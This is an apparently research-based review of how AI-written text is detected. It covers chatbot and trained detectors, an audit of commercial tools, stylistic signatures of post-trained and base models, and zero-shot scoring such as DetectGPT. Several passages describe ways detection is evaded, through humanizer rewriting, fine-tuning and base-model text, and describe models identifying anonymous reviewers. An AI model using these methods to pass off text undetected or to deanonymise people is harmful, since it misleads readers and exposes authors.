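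Small per-sentence error rates also add up over the essays, which average 21 sentences. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4, with an error rate of 0.3%, would falsely flag at least one sentence in about 6% of entirely human essays, and Haiku, with a rate of 8.8%, would do so in about 86%. Real errors probably cluster in certain essays, so fewer students would be affected, but a teacher who treated a single flagged sentence as proof would still accuse many innocent students.

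Edits were sometimes harder to find after further editing. In essays, GPT-5.4 caught 44% of the edited sentences after the third stage, a change of style, but only 24% after the fourth, which shortened them. It caught 59% after the sixth stage and 38% after the last. In separate tests that held the share of edited sentences fixed, the chatbots were generally worse at detecting shortened sentences than expanded ones, possibly because shortening mostly removes words, whereas expanding makes the AI add new ones.

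Missing a sentence is also not always a clear mistake. The models had to label each sentence "human-written" or "AI-generated", but any sentence an AI had edited counted as AI-generated, even if the edit only tidied the punctuation. For several kinds of edit, the AI was also told to use a natural, human-written style. Even at the final stage, the facts and the order of the sentences came from a person. The newest frontier models are much better at identifying passages a model wrote from scratch.

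## Trained detectors and the frontier models that now match them

A specialised detector has an advantage over a chatbot that is simply asked whether a text is AI-written, because the detector is trained on a huge number of passages labelled as human or AI. This kept the best detectors well ahead for years, but the newest chatbots have now caught up, at least on text that a model wrote from scratch.

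### Turning a language model into a detector

Many detectors begin as ordinary language models. The developer adds a classification output, which turns the model's activations into a single score between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the list of activations for a text, $w$ a list of weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

which serves as the probability that the text is AI-written. The model then processes texts labelled human or AI. The penalty for each text is the surprise of the correct label, $-\ln p$ for an AI text and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a human one, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Confident mistakes are expensive. A score of 0.99 on a human text costs 4.6 nats, while a score of 0.01 costs almost nothing.

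Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. A method that takes less compute freezes the network and trains only $w$ and $b$, which makes the detector a probe.

The labelled texts should come in matched pairs. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, the detector could score perfectly just by telling reviews from essays. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) therefore built the AI texts in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* from human ones. They gave a model a blog post and asked for a similar one, or gave it a newspaper headline with keywords and asked for the abstract. Their dataset has 1 billion tokens of human writing and 1.9 billion tokens from 21 language models.

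Developers can also look for hard negatives, which are human texts that an early version of the detector wrongly flags as AI-written. A stiff cover letter might be one. They can then add these texts to the training data, labeled as human, so that the detector learns from its errors.

The last step is to choose the score at which the detector labels a text as AI-written. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, a developer can run the detector on 10,000 new human texts and set the threshold so that it flags no more than 100 of them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call such a limit a policy cap. Testing a strict cap requires a lot of human text. They try a cap of 1 in 10,000 with only 1,992 human passages, so a single false flag would exceed it. Even a detector with no false flags on those passages could have a false-positive rate as high as about 0.15%,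 by the usual 95% confidence limit.

### High scores on familiar generators

Gromadzki and colleagues trained detectors on the activations of 16 language models, leaving the models themselves unchanged. The detectors classified between 99.3% and 99.6% of tokens correctly, and the one using Microsoft's Phi-4 did best. The experiment did not test whether they could find an AI-written sentence inside a human essay, because every text was labelled entirely human or entirely AI. The score for each token also used the activations at the end of the text, after the model had processed all of it.

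The test texts came from the same 21 generators and the same kinds of prompt as the training texts. An existing open-source detector scored 88% on the test set, but it had not trained on this collection and could process only the first 768 tokens of each text. The two scores are also not directly comparable, because the 88% is measured over texts and the 99.6% over tokens.

The researchers expected a model to be especially good at detecting its own writing. They trained 20 models to pick out their own text from everything else, added a detector for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and called a text AI if any of the 21 detectors flagged it. This caught 98.8% of AI texts, but overall accuracy was only 71.3%. The published figures imply that the combined detector flagged about 61% of human texts. If the individual detectors erred independently, each would need to flag only 4.4% of human texts to produce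 that combined rate.

Sixteen of the models also learned to detect text from GPT-4.1 nano, and all sixteen detected it more accurately than their own. The comparison puts self-detection at a slight disadvantage, because a Qwen model has to distinguish its text from that of five closely related models, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was the only OpenAI model in the collection.

*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used 73,193 texts, made up of New York Times articles and versions by six language models. Eleven teams submitted results, which were scored by F1, which combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The winning team combined several fine-tuned copies of DeBERTa, a small language model, and scored a perfect 1.0000 on telling human from AI text. The next four teams all scored above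 0.99. But the training and test texts again came from the same six generators, and all the human writing came from one newspaper.

Identifying which of the six models wrote a text was harder. The same team won with a score of 0.9531, and the lowest score was 0.1874, hardly better than guessing.

### An independent audit of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas, two University of Chicago economists, tested products that they had not built. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, keeping its substance but not its wording. The audit covered three commercial detectors and an open-source one built on a small language model called RoBERTa. With a cut-off of 0.5, the error rates were:

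| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram first. GPTZero missed less text than Pangram did from three of the four generators, so Pangram's lead at this cut-off comes from its lack of false positives. OriginalityAI's misses come mostly from the cut-off. Its AUROC on novel excerpts by Claude Opus 4 was 0.9999, but it gave many of them low scores, and the best cut-off for novels was about 0.003.

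The audit also reports lower error rates when it uses the best cut-off for each genre. These rates are optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same texts they used to measure the errors. An ordinary user would not guess Pangram's best cut-offs, which were 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

Half of the human passages came from old novels, and some excerpts contained no full stops. A standard readability formula put the average human excerpt at school grade 45, against grade 10 for GPT-4.1's versions, a difference that makes them easy to separate. The shorter genres are a better test, and Pangram still did well on them. Among human passages under 50 words, it flagged 0% of news and blog posts, 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-written.

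### Unfamiliar generators, edited text and non-native writers

A detector can go out of date. The RoBERTa detector in the audit was trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its AUROC on news was below 0.5, worse than guessing, for at least three of the four newer generators. Commercial developers can retrain their detectors as new models come out, but always with some delay.

Rewriting AI text can also help it evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a tool advertised as making AI text undetectable. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres. OriginalityAI missed around 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. The test covered only one tool at its default settings, and rewriting by hand might have worked better.

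Text that starts with a person and then passes through an AI is harder to classify. In tests by Desai and colleagues, ProseLens, a recent detector trained to judge who wrote the wording of a text, correctly classified 93.9% of fully AI texts but only 45.7% of texts in which an AI had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

The objection with the most serious consequences is that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reported such a bias. The human texts that Desai and colleagues collected include 657 essays by English learners. The study does not report a separate error rate for these essays, but the total number of human texts a detector flagged sets an upper limit on it. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English human texts, so it flagged no learner essays. Claude Opus 5.5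 flagged about ten texts, so its error rate on learner essays was at most about 1.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, flagged about 208, which could include nearly a third of the learner essays.

The strongest current detectors do not appear to have a large bias against learners of English. This finding does not cover people writing in other languages, because Desai and colleagues left all non-English text out of the false-positive test in case some of it was machine translation.

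### Separate questions about prose and ideas

Desai and colleagues ask a chatbot who wrote each text's prose and who came up with its ideas. The ideas are what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation. The prose and the ideas can each come from a person or an AI, which gives four combinations.

Every model gets the same prompt. The model first lists numbered observations, each with a quotation, the type of author it suggests, how strongly, and why. It then weighs the evidence, names the deciding factor, and estimates, from 0 to 1, what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from an AI. A share of 0.5 or more counts as a verdict of AI. Writing out the explanation raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy in judging where the ideas came from by more than 10 points for texts in which an AI had put a person's ideas into words.

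In one example, people had retold AI-invented stories in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 judged the ideas of a fable about a lantern and a firefly to be 90% AI, citing its stock choices and stated moral. It judged the prose only 10% AI because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Both verdicts were correct. (Here imperfect English counted as evidence of a human, the opposite of the bias that worries teachers.)

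The explanations do not always show what produced the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated modern language models. When the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on prose or on ideas changed. That was no more than when they reran the same prompt, so the verdicts apparently did not depend on the dates.

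The corpus combines 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. After exclusions it has 36,427 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on prose.

| Detector | Fully human | AI ideas, human prose | Fully AI | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 83.3 |
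| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 38.5 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 96.7 | not scored |
| ProseLens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 45.7 |

The best chatbots do as well as Pangram on the three combinations that allow a comparison. On ideas, they average 89% to 90% across the four combinations, compared with 87% for IdeaLens, a detector trained for that purpose.

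Those averages give each combination equal weight, but only 50 stories have AI ideas in human prose, so each of them counts for half a percentage point. GPT-6.1 Sol beats IdeaLens on ideas by about three points, one of which comes from two stories.

### False positives and the comparison with Pangram

Of the 9,687 English texts written by humans, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, a difference too small to rank them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each wrongly flagged about 0.1%, ten times Carbon's rate. At that rate, a detector would still falsely accuse only about one in a thousand human essays, if the essays resembled the texts in the test.

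Most of these datasets were public before the newest models finished training, so their training data may include some of the texts. Desai and colleagues checked for this using 200 stories that date from after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main corpus. They also used 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test was released. The chatbots' labels matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of these articles, and the chatbots flagged as AI-written 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram labeled human.

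The news test can't show which detector was right when they disagreed, or reveal mistakes that they share. The main corpus does not have this problem, because its labels come from the original datasets. Pangram's maker also employs one of the project's researchers and gave the project free credits. Desai and colleagues cite some outside support for the result. In a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at recognising AI prose.

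At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol is also much cheaper, at $27 per 1,000 documents against $376 for Pangram.

### From 27% to 91%

To measure progress, Desai and colleagues tested 72 models released since July 2024 on a sample of 860 documents. They counted an answer as correct only if both labels were right, and again weighted the four combinations equally. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 59%. The paper reports 91% for current frontier models.

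With four combinations, a model that always answered "human" to both questions would score 25%, so GPT-4o had almost no useful ability at this task. The 91% is the score of the best model, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 got the ideas right 87% of the time in the same sample, so it got both labels right at most 87% of the time.

The researchers did not run Fable 5.2 on the full corpus because of the cost. The three best models they did run on it got both labels right 83.6% to 84.8% of the time. If every document counts equally, their scores rise to about 92%, mainly because the stories with AI ideas in human prose, which are rare and difficult, then barely affect the score.

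The improvement is still very large, and it closely follows the models' general ability. Across 61 of the models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks. Developers may not have needed to train these models to detect AI text.

### Naming the AI company

Desai and colleagues tested whether models can tell which company's model wrote a text, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon almost always recognised text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even Fable 5.2 recognised only 35% of the text from the other eight companies.

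Detecting AI text and identifying its source are different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol is as good as Opus 5.5 at separating human from AI prose, but it named the right company for only 59% of texts from the big three AI companies, while Opus 5.5 did so for 98%.

The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, citing the same dry wit in both. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the resemblance. In other misattributions to Claude, the detectors cited few of its typical traits and seem to have named it only because they did not recognise the real author.

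### Naming the person

Identifying a human author is a much larger problem because there is no short list of possible answers. The unpublished conference reviews are the cleanest test because neither the texts nor their authorship had ever been public. The set contained 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews when the scoring allowed variations such as abbreviated first names, and for 50.1% when it required an exact match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.4%.

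A model can identify a reviewer from clues other than writing style. Among 1,559 reviews from open-review journals, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. A text's subject can also point to the people who work on it. Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of 34 recent papers about language technology when given five keywords about the topic, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

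Wording also affects accuracy. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide their authors' styles while keeping the content. On a separate set of private reviews contributed by six people, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. On stories and papers, it fell by only about three points in the reported cases, presumably because the models could still recognize the authors from the subject and plot.

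How much of a person's writing the model saw in training seems to have the strongest influence on whether it can identify them. When Fable 5.2 rated its familiarity with reviewers by name, from 0 to 3, it identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it recognised 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% by users with no recent activity there. Its stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to its accuracy, as answers on public texts with a stated confidence of at least 25% were correct 87% of the time.

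The same knowledge can help a model write like someone. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, then tried to identify the target of each imitation. Among the accounts it knew well, it succeeded at least once for 45% of those it had recognised from real comments and 4% of those it had not. This fits the argument that an ideal predictor able to write differently for different authors can also tell them apart. However, Opus was judging its own imitations, and a human reader might have found them less convincing.

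### Why other 2026 results are weaker

The poor results that Baidya and colleagues and Bsharat and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 are compatible with these results, because much of the difference comes from the models tested. Baidya and colleagues' best commercial model was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the GPT-4o that scored 27% here. Bsharat and colleagues used newer models but turned their reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Cheap models are still much weaker than the best ones. Even with the new prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught only 38.5% of the texts with human ideas in AI prose, and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught only 52.3%.

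The prompts also differ, in that Desai and colleagues require quotations and reasons before a verdict, while Baidya and colleagues mostly read only a "yes" or "no". Every model got the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the rise from 27% to 91%. But part of the rise may come from reasoning, which the newer models used and GPT-4o did not.

Length also matters. Bsharat and colleagues wanted a label for every sentence, while the documents in the newer corpus average 751 words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sentence is 1.2 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. One such sentence barely changes the odds, but twenty multiply them by about 38 if each adds independent evidence.

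The figures of 97% and above are for text that an AI wrote entirely. When an AI had rewritten or polished a human's text, or put a human's ideas into words, the best models reached 81% to 83%. These texts include documents from Bsharat and colleagues' benchmark, so this kind of text was difficult in the newer study too.

Even those figures depend on the benchmark's rule that any AI editing makes a text AI prose. If an AI changed 2% of the words in an essay, a model could correctly estimate an AI share of 0.02, answer "human" and be marked wrong.

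### What the results leave open about base models

All 72 models in the comparison had gone through post-training, which the test depends on because it requires them to follow a long prompt, collect evidence and fill in a form. A base model would probably just continue the prompt, as GPT-2 does, and that would reveal little about whether it could tell the texts apart.

Desai and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect AI text by training on web text, 31.1% of which was AI-generated in August 2026, by one estimate that counted only good-quality text. The results on individual people make this plausible, because a model that recognises an obscure Reddit user most likely learned about that user in pretraining, so the base model would have the same knowledge. But post-training may enable the model to use such knowledge for detection, and it also exposes the model to a great deal of assistant-style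 writing.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. They could use the probabilities each model assigns or a probe on its activations, since neither measure requires the base model to answer questions.

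## How assistant-tuned writing differs from base-model and human writing

Chatbots have a recognisable writing style, and most of it comes from post-training. Base models' grammar and vocabulary are much closer to those of human writers. A detector that has learned the chatbot style may therefore miss text from a base model.

### The same model before and after post-training

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues compared human writing with text from six models. They began with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, transcribed speech and television scripts. From each they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words, gave a model the first, and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's continuation with the second passage.

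Four of the models were Meta's Llama 3 base and post-trained "Instruct" models, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, whose base versions are not public. After discarding refusals and unusable answers, the researchers had continuations from every model for 8,290 texts. They repeated the exercise on 9,615 texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English.

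In each passage they counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe how kinds of speech and writing differ. The following paragraph is invented, with some of these features in bold, along with one word that GPT-4o overuses:

> The village library reopened on Monday, **drawing a large crowd**. The **renovation** of the reading room and the **replacement** of the roof took two years. **That the work finished on time** was a relief to the council. Visitors admired the **bright and spacious** interior, **praising its intricate ceiling**. Several shelves **were damaged** in the move.

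| Feature | In the paragraph | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "drawing a large crowd", "praising its intricate ceiling" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the work finished on time" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "renovation", "replacement" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination (matching words or phrases joined by "and") | "bright and spacious" | 1.9 times |
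| Passive with no agent | "were damaged" | about half |
| Overused word | "intricate" | 119 times |

A classifier would divide each count by the length of the text. Two participial clauses in 55 words give a rate of 36 per thousand words, and one more would raise it to about 55, so the rates mean little in a text this short. People's style also varies within a single text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by measuring the gap between a model and an author relative to the usual gap between two consecutive human passages.

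Like GPT-4o, the Instruct versions of Llama tended to write dense prose full of nouns. All four post-trained models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, while the base versions of Llama stayed much closer to that rate. The larger models were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones.

Vocabulary changed in the same way. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. The larger Llama Instruct model overused "unease" and "palpable". The base models' most overused words look more like accidents. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one of its texts repeated the name 308 times.

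Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify whether a human or one of the six models had written a passage. Using only the Biber features, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of machine passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as machine-written. The latter is its false-positive rate, which is far higher than that of the best commercial detectors.

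When forests had to distinguish human writing from only one model's, they typically reached 93% to 98%, even when trained on one collection and tested on the other. They did less well on base models. A simpler classifier, which only adds up a weighted score for each feature, did about as well as the forests on post-trained models but reached only about 75% on base models. Base-model writing therefore seems to differ from human writing partly in how features combine, which the simpler classifier cannot capture.

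### Why models overuse "delve"

Researchers have used word counts to look for the stage of post-training that makes assistant writing different. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than people did in abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

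The training text did not seem to be the cause, because the 21 words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing. According to one popular theory, "delve" came from the English of the workers who rated chatbot answers, perhaps Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this theory in a collection of national varieties of English. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is too few to conclude much about a word this rare.

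The raters' preferences might still be responsible for the overused words. In preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to write more like the ones they chose. In Juzek and Ward's first test of this idea, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words and showed no significant preference overall. They did tend to reject abstracts with "delve" in the opening sentence, possibly because they already associated the word with AI.

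In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B. The Instruct version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base version. The largest reported increase, over 8,000% for "nuanced", is less reliable because the word appeared only once or twice in all the base model's text. For many words, post-training moved the model away from human usage. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used all but one of them significantly more than the human authors did.

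The researchers then had Llama Instruct write hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They removed every abstract that contained "delve" or any of 20 other notorious AI words. They made 30 pairs from the rest, each matching an abstract full of words that Llama Instruct favours with one of similar length that had few. Participants from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

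Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but their main test treats the ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, but the result they report from it tests the preference against 0% instead of 50%. The published figures from that analysis imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

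Even if the preference is real, it may be too weak to explain the overuse. In the standard model of preference training, if raters choose one text over another with probability $q$, an ideally trained model's odds of writing the first instead of the second increase by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With $q = 0.524$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor is about 2.6. "Underscore" became about 29 times as common. Repeated rounds of training or stronger preferences among real raters could make up the difference, but so could another stage of post-training.

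Training on example conversations is one possible cause of these differences. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, Google's open model. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, so each had picked up a distinctive style from examples alone. Juzek and Ward consider examples an unlikely cause of overused words, since nobody had shown that link. Sun and colleagues' result makes examples harder to rule out, although it only explains how a style spreads from one model to another, not where it began.

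It is also uncertain what causes the habit of correcting a claim nobody made ("It's not a library, it's a community"). *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes it to preference training but acknowledges that its comparison of people with post-trained models cannot identify the cause.

### Telling one model's text from another's

Models also differ from each other. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text, choosing among five chatbots, four smaller post-trained models, or the base versions of those four. They then altered the texts and trained a new classifier for each kind of alteration to find out what the classifiers relied on. The table shows the percentage of texts the classifiers attributed correctly.

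| Text | Five chatbots | Four post-trained models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words shuffled, punctuation removed | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting only, such as headings and lists | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in a paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
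| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The results for shuffled text show how much word choice alone reveals. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude often used phrases such as "according to the text". But English word habits are not fully preserved in a Chinese translation, so the models must also differ in what they include and how they arrange it. Each classifier was trained on text altered in the same way as the text it was tested on, so these scores do not show that a detector trained on ordinary chatbot text would still work after a paraphrase.

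The base models were harder to tell apart, especially Llama and Qwen, at 81.7%. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the base models continued web pages while the post-trained models answered chat requests. The experiment also included no human text, and models could be easy to tell apart from one another even if each closely resembled some human writers.

### Post-training, sampling and the prompt

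The style of AI-written text can come from the model's training, the sampling method, or the prompt. Comparisons of base and Instruct versions are the best evidence that training affects style, because both versions share an architecture and pretraining.

Sampling settings seem to matter much less, at least for post-trained models. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish texts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written under different settings. The easiest settings to distinguish were ordinary sampling and always choosing the most probable token, and the classifier was only 59.6% accurate on those, compared with 50% for guessing. This may not hold for base models, because post-training lowers a model's entropy and so leaves fewer plausible tokens for the settings to include or exclude.

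Asking models for a different style makes their writing only a little harder to identify. When Sun and colleagues told the four post-trained models to avoid all formatting, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Reinhart and colleagues asked models to match the author's own style, but the models still used participial clauses.

However, the prompt also determines whose words the model predicts. Given half an article, the base version predicts the author's next words, while the Instruct version predicts the Assistant's. The change between Llama's two versions may therefore partly reflect whose words each one predicts, and the Instruct version may still be able to predict the original author's words more accurately than its answers suggest.

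### Signatures in 2026 models

The models in these experiments are now old, and "delve" has become notorious enough for developers to train it away. Current models still have recognisable styles. The best detectors tested by Desai and colleagues could usually identify which company's model had written a text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six models to write reviews in the style of particular people. Each model's imitations still formed their own cluster on a map that placed similar reviews close together.

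Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, looked for features that eight open models share. The two that most consistently separated machine text from human text were lexical diversity, which was about two standard deviations higher in machine text, and what they call entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its use of different words, not uncertainty about the next token. A simple classifier using 14 such features was more than 90% accurate for seven of the models, but only 79% accurate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

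*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) seems to contradict this by finding that people use a larger vocabulary than models and vary their phrases more. But both results can be true, because a model may avoid repeating a word within one text and still use the same phrases across thousands of texts. In that paper's larger collections, the models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people wrote it 870 times.

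Other differences depend on the kind of writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a model's help had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. Scientific prose is already impersonal, which leaves less room for that change. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a classifier using linguistic features of scientific texts had an AUROC of only 0.65.

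### The Assistant's style and machine authorship

A detector trained on chatbot text can succeed by recognising the Assistant's style, without learning anything common to all machine text. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* by giving GPTZero and Pangram text from base models, which is not written in that style. The detectors often judged this text overwhelmingly human, but did not make the same mistake with text from the post-trained versions of the models. Pangram's excellent scores on chatbot essays are therefore weak evidence that it can detect machine text in general.

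In *From Text to Source*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023) had already reported a similar gap. They gave dozens of open models the first ten words of web pages to continue, then trained a separate classifier on each model's output and tested it on the other models' output. Larger models were generally harder to detect. Classifiers trained on chat models did poorly on base models, except for the one trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Classifiers trained on base models did fairly well on both kinds.

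The last result seems to conflict with Reinhart and colleagues' finding that classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than guessing on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. But those classifiers used only the Biber features, and the abstracts were a different genre from their training text. Antoun and colleagues used web text throughout, with classifiers that processed the full wording. They also generated all their AI text with settings that favour the most probable words, which may have given base and chat models a shared trait that freer sampling would have removed.

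Further training can also remove the Assistant's style from a chatbot. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to write like people on social media. Human judges correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the AI-written ones came from the original model, but only 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned model. The accuracy of automatic detectors fell by nearly 30 percentage points for a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on more data.

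People can also write like the Assistant. Almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so some scientists would use them more today even without chatbots. A person may have written all of a formal abstract that contains "underscores".

Base-model text is harder to detect than assistant-tuned text because pretraining optimizes a model to match the text it learns from. If a base model matched human writing perfectly and a program sampled from its unaltered probabilities, its continuations would be statistically identical to human ones, and no detector could do better than guess. The detection accuracy of 75% or more on Llama's base versions shows that real base models don't match human writing this closely. Newer base models may be easier to detect because their training data contains much more chatbot writing, so they may sometimes write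 in the Assistant's style without any post-training.

The proposal to ask a predictor only for human writing depends on the harder task of detecting AI text that lacks the Assistant's style. A model that recognises that style will detect a chatbot's essay when a user pastes one in. But as the predictor continues a supposedly human document, most of the text it processes may be its own output, which may contain none of the Assistant's habits.

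## Detecting machine text from a model's own probabilities

A detector can compute a score from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives a passage, without learning anything from labelled examples. Researchers call such methods zero-shot detectors, although someone still has to choose the cut-off score.

### Average log-probability and the missing prompt

The simplest score is the average log-probability of a text's tokens,

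$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is the average surprise with its sign reversed, so it ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, tried it on the output of five base models, each scoring its own text. The AUROC was 0.91 for GPT-2 but only 0.79 for the much larger GPT-NeoX.

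One weakness is that some human writing is very predictable. A recipe, a standard contract clause or a much-quoted speech can have a lower perplexity than most chatbot essays.

Machine text can also score as surprising because the detector isn't given the prompt. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a news report about geese that play chess. Given the request, the chatbot might assign "geese" a probability of 0.3, while the detector, given only the report, might assign it 0.0001. The word's surprise rises from 1.2 nats to 9.2, which raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by about half. A detector that uses average log-probability may well rate the chatbot's report as more human than a person's recipe for scones.

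Both problems arise because the score isn't compared with what would be normal for the text. A perplexity of 15 is high for a recipe but low for a report about geese that play chess, so later methods estimate what perplexity to expect from a particular text.

### DetectGPT and altered copies

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model, T5, replaces about 15% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, and the program repeats this to make around a hundred copies. The scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy. The score is

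$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big],$$

where $q$ is the model that makes the copies and the second term is the copies' average log-probability. If a model wrote the text, it mostly chose words it found probable, so changes tend to make the text less probable and $d$ is positive. Changes to a human text can make it more or less probable, so $d$ is nearer zero. The geese largely cancel out, because most of the copies still contain them.

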